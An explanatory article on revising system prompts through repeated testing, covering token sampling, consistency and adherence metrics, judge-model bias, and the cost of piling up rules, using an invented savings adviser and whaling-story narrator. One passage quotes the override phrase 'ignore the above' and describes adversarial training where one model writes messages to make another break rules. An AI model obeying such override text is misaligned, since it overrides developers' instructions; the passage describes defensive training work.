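# Revising system prompts by repeated testing: what it can and cannot guarantee about a language model's output

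## What a system prompt does and how it is revised

A system prompt is text that the developer of an AI product writes in advance and gives to a language model at the start of every conversation. It assigns the model a role and a tone, and lists things to do or avoid. A bank with a savings assistant, or a games company whose product narrates stories, rarely trains its own model. It usually pays for access to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and steers it with a system prompt. Some system prompts are a single line long, while the one for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, is 1,700 words, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

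Developers seldom get a system prompt right the first time. They test it on sample requests, read the outputs, change a sentence and test again, often dozens of times. Usually they want consistency. For example, two customers in the same position should get the same advice, and a story should still follow its own rules on the fiftieth turn. How much consistency repeated testing can secure depends on how a model generates output from its input.

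### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. The softmax function raises the number e to each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

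The program could pick the most likely token every time. The same text and model would then in principle always give the same output (commercial services can vary even at fixed settings), but the writing would be generic and repetitive. Most products instead sample the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how predictable the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Early draws matter most because everything later builds on them, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will continue differently from one that opens with "It depends".

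The system prompt comes at the start of this text. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, gives an example in its guide *Chat templates*. The system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two into one string, with markers to show whose text is whose, and adds a last marker where the reply should begin. The model continues from there. The guide notes that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens", even though it looks like a dialogue.

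In an ordinary program, a line that blocks any reply containing the word "bitcoin" runs the same way every time. In a system prompt, the same rule is input to the model's calculation rather than code that executes. It changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so an instruction can make a forbidden sentence very unlikely without ruling it out. Common variants of sampling discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but this mostly removes gibberish and can leave fluent sentences that break the developer's rule.

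Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on a fixed set of user requests while varying the system prompt. The prompts covered eight priorities, each at three levels of explicitness and in three wordings. Across about 2.4 million responses, prompts that told the model to ask when a request was unclear raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and prompts that told it to refuse harmful requests raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. These are not obedience rates, since many of the requests were clear or harmless and called for neither behaviour. They are also rough, because a small language model labelled the responses, and a human who checked 105 of the labels agreed with 69%. Still, every priority that the researchers checked shifted behaviour in the intended direction, though none had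 an all-or-nothing effect.

Their second finding matters more to anyone revising a prompt, since a natural response to a failing instruction is to spell it out. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured separately how well refusals distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (d′, higher when the distinction is sharper) and how ready the model was to refuse at all (the criterion, lower when it refuses more readily). When prompts went from vague to explicit, with a default for doubtful cases, the average criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. The explicit prompts led to more refusals of harmful requests largely because they made the model readier to refuse any request. A model with the vague prompts' averages would refuse 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones. With the explicit prompts' averages, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%.

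### One system prompt, many inputs

Consider two invented products. The first is a savings adviser on a bank's website, with this system prompt:

1. You advise customers of a high-street bank on saving. Use plain English and at most 150 words.
2. Before you recommend anything, find out whether the customer has debts.
3. Customers should clear credit card debt first, then build up three months' spending in an instant-access account.
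4. Never recommend particular shares, funds or cryptocurrencies.
5. Give customers in the same position the same advice.

The second is the narrator of an interactive story:

1. You narrate an interactive story aboard a whaling ship in 1840. The user plays the ship's surgeon.
2. Write in the second person and the present tense, in at most 120 words a turn.
3. Never decide what the surgeon says, does or feels.
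4. The cook, Pruitt, is mute. He never speaks.
5. End each turn at a moment when the surgeon has to act.

Both prompts have a typical number of rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from two public libraries of custom assistants and found that each contained an average of 5.1 rules specific enough to grade as pass or fail. Some of these prompts are stranger than the whaling ship one. One casts the model as Carlos the Duck, a resident of Baltimore's Inner Harbor, who may communicate only by quacks and gestures and must keep his backstory secret until a user types one exact phrase.

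The model receives the same five lines for every customer of the bank, but no two customers give it the same input. Suppose two customers each have £5,000 to save and owe £2,000 on a credit card.

| Part of the input | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The five lines | The same five lines |
| Stored memory | Empty | A note from March: owes £2,000 on a credit card |
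| Conversation so far | Empty | Eleven messages about the cost of a holiday |
| New message | "Where should I put £5,000?" | "got 5k spare, is an ISA worth it" |

An ISA is a British tax-free savings account. The five lines should lead to the same advice for both customers, but whether they do depends on probabilities that the model computes from two quite different texts. The fifth line cannot help much, because the model has no access to what it told one customer when it answers the other. It can follow that line only by chance, or because the other four lines leave little room for the answers to differ.

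Some of the model's input comes from outside the developer's system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates five layers: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data from documents or tools. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise treats custom instructions and memory as features of the product around the model. A developer who tests with an empty memory and no history is not testing what the model receives for a customer who has both.

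The narrator's system prompt is about 60 words long, and it becomes a smaller share of what the model reads as the story goes on. After fifty turns, each with 120 words from the narrator and perhaps 20 from the player, the story is 7,000 words long and the system prompt makes up less than 1% of the text. Most of the rest is prose sampled from the model, so two players who begin with the same message can be in different stories by the second paragraph. A very long conversation may not fit in the text the model can read at once. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ChatGPT then shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

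Companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages, so that users can't simply cancel it by typing "ignore the above". OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and gives text from tools and documents no authority of its own. (OpenAI calls the developer's text the developer message and keeps the word "system" for its own messages.) Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the developer to a fairly trusted employer. If an airline's system prompt forbids talk of the weather, the model should assume there is a sensible business reason, as a new employee would, and tell the customer that it cannot discuss the subject. Anthropic adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that no developer can remove. In either case, as Mu and colleagues stress, the model learns this priority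 from examples and rewards rather than having it programmed in. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such training method at OpenAI: a second model writes messages designed to make the first break a rule, a short program checks whether it did, and training rewards replies that follow the rule. This raised average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, a large gain that still leaves some failures.

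### The revision cycle

A developer writes a system prompt, runs it on a set of test cases, and then repeatedly reads the failures, changes the text and reruns the cases. Say the bank's developer has 40 test cases, and in six of them the adviser recommends an account without first asking about debts. She notices that all six customers asked a yes-or-no question, so she adds "even if the customer asks a yes-or-no question" to the end of the second line. She then has to rerun all 40 cases, because the new words are part of the input in every case and also shift the probabilities in the 34 that passed. Perhaps five of the six now pass, but two replies that passed before now run over 150 words.

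Much of the work comes before revision starts. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* tells developers to have success criteria, a way to test against them and a first draft before they try to improve a prompt, and warns that changing the prompt is not the best fix for every failure. An older version, *Prompt engineering*, allots most of the time to building the tests. Actual practice seems less systematic. Participants in the workshop behind *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, described prompting methods as largely informal and often learned by trial and error.

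Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, attributes part of this to the time and money that testing takes. Trying a prompt by hand is nearly free and gives an answer in seconds, while running a full test set is slower and more expensive. Forty cases with five runs each make 200 replies to generate and judge, and thirty revisions make 6,000. Developers are therefore tempted to check a handful of outputs and move on. Dingler compares the result to overfitting in machine learning, because the developer has fitted the wording to a few inputs and hasn't measured how it performs on the rest.

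"Iterating" can also mean asking a model to improve an answer it has already given, which is a different activity from revising a system prompt. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) studied this over twelve turns, showing the model only its previous output and a request to improve it. In programming tasks, the stronger models did best on the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 solved up to 90% of the problems, but pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth. In hard mathematics, a small Llama model reached about 82% by the last turn when told to elaborate each step, against 34% when told to "improve it". A normal chat keeps the original question in view, so the drop in programming performance is probably larger than what users see. The advantage of specific feedback applies more readily to prompt revision, because a failed test case shows the developer what to be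 specific about. But revising a system prompt has a wider effect than improving one person's answer, because it changes every later conversation, including the kinds that were already going well.

### Four strengths of claim

After thirty revisions, the bank's developer has a prompt that passes all 40 of her test cases. The safest thing she can tell the bank is that the prompt worked in those cases. Dingler words the equivalent claim for a prompt tested by hand as "this prompt worked on this input against this model today". Her statement is true, but it doesn't cover customer messages she didn't think of or a second run of the messages she tested.

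She might prefer to say that the new prompt is better on average than the old one. To support that claim, she has to run both versions on the same cases, with enough runs of each to tell a real difference from chance. Even if the claim is well supported, the product can still be poor. An adviser that improves from 70% correct to 80% is still wrong for one customer in five. An average can also rise while results get worse for some group of customers.

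A bank will often need a firmer claim, one that limits the adviser's failure rate with a stated confidence, such as "It makes a recommendation before asking about debts in no more than 2% of conversations, with 95% confidence." Dingler proposes similar contracts for prompts in general, such as requiring at least 95% of outputs on a reference set to fit the required format. Such a claim needs a definition of failure and a sample that resembles the real conversations, and the sample has to be larger than most people would guess. A prompt that fails 14% of the time will still pass twenty independent test runs in a row about one time in twenty. Twenty clean runs therefore support a claim of "at most 14%" with 95% confidence, which is far weaker than "at most 2%". Even a 2% failure rate means 200 failures a day for a product that handles 10,000 conversations a day.

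The strongest claim is that something always or never happens, for example that the adviser never recommends a particular share or that Pruitt never speaks. Such a claim covers every user, every conversation history and every random sample of the model's output, including replies to messages nobody has thought of yet. Passing any number of tests cannot prove it, though one counterexample refutes it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its own far larger effort, because no training process can cover all the rare situations that come up in real use. Writing "never" in a system prompt gives the model an instruction, but the developer still needs to measure how often the model follows it.

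## Deciding what consistent output means and measuring it

The developer of the savings adviser can't test whether it gives "the same advice", as the fifth line of its prompt requires, until she decides what has to be the same. Suppose the customer who owes £2,000 gets this reply in one run: "Clear the card first, then put the other £3,000 in an instant-access account." A second run produces "Before you save anything, pay off what you owe. Keep the rest somewhere you can reach it quickly." The two replies share few words but give the same advice. A third run produces "Put the £5,000 in an instant-access account first, then clear the card from your salary." Its wording is much closer to the first reply's, but it reverses the two steps, and the bank cares about the order.

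The narrator's plots should vary from run to run, because players who start a second voyage want a different storm or none. The rules should stay fixed, and so should any fact that a particular story has established. If the mate loses a leg on turn 12, he can't climb the rigging on turn 30. A single consistency score would count plot changes together with broken rules and contradicted facts. A developer who lowered the temperature to improve that score would get duller plots, and the cook might still talk when he shouldn't.

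### Requirements that a test can check

Both developers can start by writing down what must hold in every reply and what may vary.

| Product | Must hold | May vary | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Makes no recommendation before it knows whether the customer has debts | How it asks | Judge model or person |
| Adviser | Puts clearing credit card debt first, if there is any | Wording, examples | Judge model or person |
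| Adviser | Stays within 150 words | Length below that | Short program |
| Narrator | Gives Pruitt no spoken words | What Pruitt does | Judge model or person |
| Narrator | Leaves the surgeon's words, acts and feelings to the player | Everything around the surgeon | Judge model or person |
| Narrator | Keeps to facts already established | Plot, weather, new characters | Judge model with a list of the facts |

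Each row has a yes-or-no answer for a single reply, which separates adherence (whether a reply obeys the prompt) from consistency (whether replies agree with one another). If ten replies all recommend an account without asking about debts, they are consistent but all break the rule.

The last column matters because the checkers make different mistakes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine developers built automatic checks for a model's output. The developers generally wanted code to check formats, counts and fixed phrases, and a judge model for fuzzier criteria. A program counts 150 words more reliably than a person. But a program that searches for "Pruitt said" will miss a line like "'Aye,' came the cook's voice" and wrongly flag "Pruitt said nothing".

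### Four ways to compare runs

**Exact match** is the share of runs that produce identical text. It works for an output with few possible values, such as an account type, but is nearly useless for prose. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three small models answered 100 questions ten times each. The answers averaged only about 53 tokens, yet 756 of the 1,000 were distinct.

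**Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs of runs whose replies have the same label, such as the same recommendation. With k runs there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten runs form 45. Say seven runs advise A, to clear the card first, and three advise B, to save first. The A runs form 21 agreeing pairs and the B runs form 3, so 24 of 45 pairs agree, or 53%. This estimates how often two customers who send the same message would get the same advice. A score of 53% shows less consistency than it may seem to, because ten runs with only two possible recommendations can't score below 44%, the result of an even split.

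**Two-way entailment** compares meanings without needing labels. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Clear the card, then put £3,000 in an instant-access account" entends "Clear the card first", but the shorter text doesn't entail the longer one, because it leaves out the £3,000. A model trained to detect entailment scores each pair of replies in both directions, and a program combines the two scores. If both scores are high, the replies mean the same thing. A low combined score may mean that the replies contradict each other, or only that one has more detail, so someone has to read the low-scoring pairs.

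The obvious alternative is to measure how similar two texts are. Wu and colleagues compared several such measures with ratings from 2,976 people, who judged how close pairs of answers were in meaning. The best measure correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 for individual pairs, and at about 0.8 when the researchers combined the pairs into a score for each question. All the measures generally did worse on questions from real chatbot users than on those from a standard research set. They are also a problem for advice, because opposite recommendations, such as "clear the card first" and "clear the card last", can be very similar texts.

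In **checklist scoring**, a judge model receives the conversation, the reply and a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply put clearing the card first?" The answers measure adherence directly and also supply the labels for pairwise agreement. If the answer to a question is yes for seven runs and no for three, pairwise agreement is again 53%.

### The Carnegie Mellon study of security advice

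Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, applied entailment and checklists to questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched a public collection of 3.2 million conversations for questions about digital security and privacy. They chose 270 that asked for advice, 30 in each of nine areas such as account management and online harassment. Five models answered every question ten times at their default settings, giving 2,700 answers per model.

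Two models drafted a checklist for each question, and two researchers merged and edited the drafts. Three judge models then scored every answer from 1 to 10 and quoted the sentences relevant to each item on the checklist. To measure consistency, an entailment model scored all 45 pairs of answers to each question, comparing only the quoted sentences so that differences in greetings or closing offers of help did not affect the result. A question counted as consistently answered if its average score was above 0.5.

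| Model | Mean quality (1–10) | Questions with a mean score of at least 7 | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 262 of 270 (97.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 255 (94.4%) |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 249 (92.2%) |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 242 (89.6%) |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 263 (97.4%) |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and gave the worst answers. It led GPT-5.5 on consistency by only one question, which is effectively a tie, but scored almost two points lower on quality. Its errors included claiming that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, which it can't, and taking "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. A model that makes the same mistake in every run still scores well on consistency.

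The lenient threshold also inflates the consistency rates. If every agreeing pair scored 1 and every disagreeing pair 0, the 7–3 split between A and B would average 0.53 and count as consistent, even if it meant that a bank told three customers in ten to save before clearing their cards.

Kim and colleagues give an example of two good answers that conflict. A user asks whether a site is safe because it uses HTTPS. One answer from Claude 4.7 says that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a certificate showing that the site controls its domain name. Another from the same model says that HTTPS "only means one specific thing", encryption. Both scored 9 or more for quality. The first is more accurate, since the certificate does tie a site to its domain. But both tell the user that HTTPS doesn't make a site safe and that they should check the domain name for lookalikes. The answers disagree on a fact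 but give the same advice, so whether they count as inconsistent depends on which requirement the developer wrote down. The paper's appendix says its printed examples come from outside the formal evaluation set, so this one doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

In another pair, both Gemini answers recommended the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one added stricter settings for private files. Neither answer is wrong, but a user who got the shorter one might leave private files readable by everyone else on the machine.

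An average over runs hides how much the scores vary, since a model that scores 80% every time can have the same mean as one that swings between 60% and 100%. *HelpBench* (2026), another test of privacy and security advice, also put every question to each model five times, but reports the mean score.

### How far to trust a judge model

The quality scores in the table come from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, which were also three of the five models under test. Kim and colleagues first used GPT-5.5 as the only judge and found signs of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 8.71 on average and no other model more than 8.32. Gemini also scored itself highest, with 9.11 to GPT-5.5's 9.04, while Claude scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than itself. The researchers responded by averaging all three judges' scores.

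Those gaps don't prove bias, because GPT-5.5's answers may have been the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was nearly three places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer barely changed the result, so the preference seems to depend on familiar style rather than on the model's name.

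Checklists reduce judges' bias toward their own answers but don't eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if they had written it themselves. Yes-or-no checks showed less of this bias than asking the judge to pick the better of two answers, and a majority vote of five judges reduced it further without removing it. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own model family.

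Self-preference matters less for someone revising a prompt than these figures suggest, because both versions of the adviser run on the same model and a judge that favours that model will tend to overrate both. The bias does more to distort a claimed pass rate or a choice between models. A bigger problem is a judge whose errors differ between the old version and the new one, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives numbers for it. Suppose that 63% of replies are good under the old prompt and 65% under the new one, and that the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. It will pass 58.55% of the old replies. If something in the new style leads it to pass only 87% of good replies, it will pass 58.3% of the new ones, so a real gain of two points will look like a small loss. Length can also affect the result. In Ansari and colleagues' single-answer test, doubling the length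 of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, so a revision that only makes the adviser wordier might look like an improvement.

The developer can estimate her judge's error rates by grading a sample of replies herself, without seeing the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to use those rates to correct the raw pass rate. Its example is a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If an adviser is right half the time, this judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its replies. The developer can correct for the judge's errors by subtracting 30% from the raw pass rate and dividing by the difference between the judge's two rates: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The same judge would fail 10% of a flawless adviser's replies, so its raw verdicts could not support the bank's claim of at most 2% failures.

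How closely judges agree with people depends heavily on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checked single replies for specific violations, and the judge agreed with them in 86.7% of cases, almost as often as they agreed with one another (88.9%). In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed list of criteria raised the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627. The adviser's requirements are similarly specific, which favours agreement.

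Model judges do worse on broad questions about quality. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare answers from four AI systems and gave three leading models the same task. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best. Agreement with the doctors' full ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal, was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. These figures are coarse because there were only four systems to rank. Still, a panel of the three judges scored −0.067, worse than two of its members. This is a reason for caution about averaging judges' scores, which cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors the judges share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three model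 judges of legal answers agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average (0.16 to 0.33).

A judge may also give different results for the same input. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same 500 pairs of answers three times, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but on average 21.2% of the individual results changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Most of the changes roughly cancelled out, and near-ties were the least stable. GPT-4.1 is an old model and picking a winner is harder than ticking a checklist, so the bank's judge will probably be more consistent. But when a test case goes from pass to fail after a revision, the developer should rerun the judge on the same reply before she blames the new wording.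 A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found two small judge models that gave identical scores in three runs for over 92% of answers, but whose scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with those of nine human raters.

The developer can test the judge by giving it replies with a known fault. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge model on pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The model changed its verdict as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. Current judges should do much better, but the developer can check hers in a few minutes by taking ten good turns from the narrator, adding a line of speech for Pruitt to each, and counting how many the judge marks as failing.

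### Criteria that change during grading

Even a perfect judge needs criteria, and people usually discover some of theirs only by grading outputs. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study were checking a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. As they graded outputs, they added criteria for failures they hadn't expected and reinterpreted the criteria they already had, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Two developers at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. Another remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when they couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable for a tweet that had "#Nike".

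The study was small, with nine people working on one task, but later work has built on it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs, because tools that require all the criteria at the start don't match how people work.

Testing the whaling story will raise such questions within a day. Pruitt writes "NO" on a slate, and he screams when a rope cuts off his finger. The developer has to decide whether either counts as speaking. The narrator writes "You feel the deck lurch", which might be a bodily sensation or the narrator deciding what the surgeon feels. The developer will probably allow the slate, and may change her mind about the lurch after reading it forty times.

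Changing a criterion is usually an improvement, but new results can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the first version of the prompt passed 80% of its test cases when the slate counted as speech, and the fifth passes 90% now that it doesn't. Some or all of that gain may come from the new rule. If the developer has kept the old outputs, she can grade them again under the new criterion without rerunning the prompt.

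Standards can also change unintentionally. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for this in a study where researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. In the second wave, each researcher also rated some of the first wave's ideas again. The study used the change in those repeated ratings to measure how far the researcher's standard had moved, then subtracted that change from the ratings of the new ideas. A developer who grades by hand can do the same by mixing a few old replies, unmarked, into each new batch.

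## Revising the prompt, by hand and by program

The bank's developer now has a list of requirements and a judge model whose error rates she knows. She runs each of her 40 test cases five times, and 24 of the 200 replies fail. She can revise the prompt herself or use a program that follows much the same steps. Both methods start from the failures, and both can break cases that used to pass.

### A round of revision by hand

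She should read all 24 failures before she edits anything, because the first few may not be typical. Then she sorts them by cause. An adviser that skips the question about debts may have no instruction that fits the situation, or it may be short of words because of another instruction, and those problems need different fixes. Her 24 failures might sort like this:

| Cause | Replies | Example | Fix |
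|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't cover the situation | 9 | A mother asks about her son's savings, and the prompt doesn't say whose debts matter | Add or widen a line |
| Two lines conflict | 6 | The adviser drops the question about debts to stay under 150 words | Say which line comes first |
| The line is clear but the model doesn't always follow it | 5 | The adviser answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question and recommends an account | Reword or move the line |
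| The test is wrong | 4 | The judge fails a reply that asks about "money you owe" | Correct the judge and leave the prompt alone |

The last row is easy to neglect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents revise a prompt that labels students' conversations with a tutoring chatbot. When the researchers sorted the errors, the largest group (38%) was conversations that fell between two labels. The human coders had disagreed about those too, so there was no shared standard for any wording of the prompt to match.

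Next she changes one thing in the prompt. If she edits three lines at once and eight more replies pass, she can't tell which edit helped, and one of them may have made some replies worse while the other two improved more. Then she reruns all 40 cases, including those that passed before, and keeps the old prompt in case the new one is worse.

Software can run the tests and keep track of revisions. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) describes a tool built at Sony for products that chain several model calls together. It scores each step, suggests a revised prompt for the step the developer picks, and reruns the whole test set once she has approved or edited the suggestion. She can also restore an earlier set of prompts. In one trial, developers used it on a five-step system for checking company documents, and accuracy on several dozen labelled documents rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. The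 trial had no comparison group revising without the tool, so the gain is better evidence that the original prompts could be improved than that the tool is effective. Sony's developers had written those prompts during ordinary work on the system, not as a weak baseline for the trial.

Many teams revise their prompts less systematically. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build products on language models, including banking chatbots. On one team, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Another team could do a proper human review only about once a month and relied on gut feeling in between. A third interviewee said, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts."

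### Growing the test set with the prompt

The developer wrote her 40 cases before she had seen many failures, so they mostly cover problems she could imagine. Lee and Kahng built a system that adds cases as the prompt changes. One of their examples is a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance.

A model first generates customer messages that the current prompt handles ambiguously, such as "How should I manage my credit score while preparing for job applications?" Suppose the chatbot refuses because the message mentions jobs. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and explains that questions about credit scores deserve an answer even if they come up in the context of work. The system then generates three similar messages, and she labels the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot fails on all three, her explanation probably describes a general problem. If it fails on only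 one, she narrows the explanation. The system drafts a new line for the prompt, which she can edit or reject. It then adds all the labelled messages to the test set and runs the full set under the old and new prompts side by side.

Lee and Kahng tested the parts of this procedure on content moderation, with simulated users who followed fixed rules about which comments to allow. About 64% of the messages that the system invented exposed a failure, compared with 3% of messages from a model asked only to write typical ones. On 20 real comments that were not used in the revision, one round of revision raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.502 with the written explanations and similar cases, and to 0.428 without them.

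The researchers then ran eight rounds. Accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after the first round, then to 0.528, 0.554, 0.570, 0.576, 0.583 and 0.591, before slipping to 0.588 in the last. The first round supplied 0.109 of the 0.180 total gain, or about 60%. The final accuracy is still poor, since tossing a coin would get half of these allow-or-reject decisions right. The simulated users had deliberately different policies, many of the comments were borderline, and the moderating model was small, so the pattern of the gains is more informative than the level of accuracy.

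Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists, also wrote moderation prompts with the full system and with a plain editor, for up to ten minutes each. Afterwards they labelled 20 comments themselves, and the researchers scored the model's decisions against their labels. The score, which combines the share of bad comments the model caught with the share of its objections that were right, averaged 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the editor. The difference is probably real (p = 0.024), but the full system also suggested wordings, which the editor didn't, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the growing test set. With the full system, participants also built larger test sets (about 14 cases against 8) and wrote longer prompts (111 words against 81).

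Adding cases to a test set makes pass rates harder to compare. Suppose version 3 of the adviser's prompt passes 36 of 40 cases (90%). The developer adds ten hard cases and writes version 4, which passes 42 of 50 (84%). Version 4 has the lower pass rate but does better on the same cases, since version 3 passes only 37 of the 50 (74%). The developer therefore has to run both versions on the current set whenever she compares them. And because she picked the new cases for their difficulty, neither version's pass rate on the 50 cases estimates how often the adviser fails real customers.

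### Fixes that cause new failures

Chen and colleagues kept a detailed record of revisions that went wrong. Their prompt had to decide, among other things, whether a student wanted help understanding a problem or just the answer. The agents revised it against 80 human-labelled conversations. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

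Early on, the labelling model misread requests to "prove this" as attempts to get answers. The agent added a rule that messages containing "prove" or "show that" count as seeking help, because a proof requires understanding. The model then gave the same label to "prove 2+2=4 for me", and kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The researchers removed the rule, which fit the failures on the agent's list but relied on a word that also appears in other kinds of messages.

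Chen and colleagues found two broader patterns in later experiments, the first of which they call over-correction. An agent moved the label "Other" to the top of the priority order and added many rules about students trying to trick the chatbot. The model began to label ordinary requests for help as "Other", and kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.78 until the agent undid part of the change. Similarly, a strongly worded fix to make the savings adviser ask about debts might lead it to ask a customer who has just mentioned a credit card bill whether they owe any money.

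The second pattern is a broken output format. An agent shortened the prompt to save money, and the model stopped giving its labels in a form that the scoring program could read. Only 7 of the 80 conversations produced a usable label, and kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.60. The previous version had produced only 39 usable labels, but this was not apparent from its kappa of 0.86. A developer who tracks one overall score should also count how many replies the checks could process.

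More rounds didn't reliably help. One agent's prompt scored 0.93 on its seventh version and 0.91 on its tenth, while its score on the label for students' follow-up messages fell from 0.83 to 0.75. Even the 0.93 overstated how well the agent's prompts worked. In a separate check on conversations the agent hadn't worked from, they averaged 0.78, compared with about 0.70 for the first draft.

### What twenty rules add up to

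The natural response to a failure is to add a rule, so rules accumulate. Suppose a prompt has 20 rules and the model keeps each one in 98% of replies. If the failures are independent, the chance that a reply keeps all 20 is 0.98^20, or 67%, so about a third of replies break at least one rule. With five rules, 90% of replies would keep them all. To keep all 20 rules in 95% of replies, the model would have to keep each one 99.7% of the time.

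Failures are rarely independent. The share of perfect replies could be as high as 98% if all the failures fell on the same few difficult messages, or as low as 60% if no two fell on the same reply. Many rules also apply only occasionally. For example, the adviser can easily follow the ban on recommending cryptocurrencies when a customer asks about a holiday fund.

A new rule also adds text that can affect how well the model follows the other rules. Suppose the twenty-first rule fixes the problem it was written for but lowers the rate at which the model follows each rule from 98% to 97%. The chance that a reply follows every rule then falls from 67% to 53%. The developer might never notice if she only reruns the cases that the new rule was meant to fix.

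Mu and colleagues tested how well models follow a growing number of rules, using a prompt much like the whaling story's. They took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text", which a short program could check. The five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero, far below 67%, as the number of rules rose to 20. The tests included no trick questions or long conversations that could explain the drop. If a pass means keeping all 20 rules and only 5% of replies pass, the model keeps the average rule about 86% of the time.

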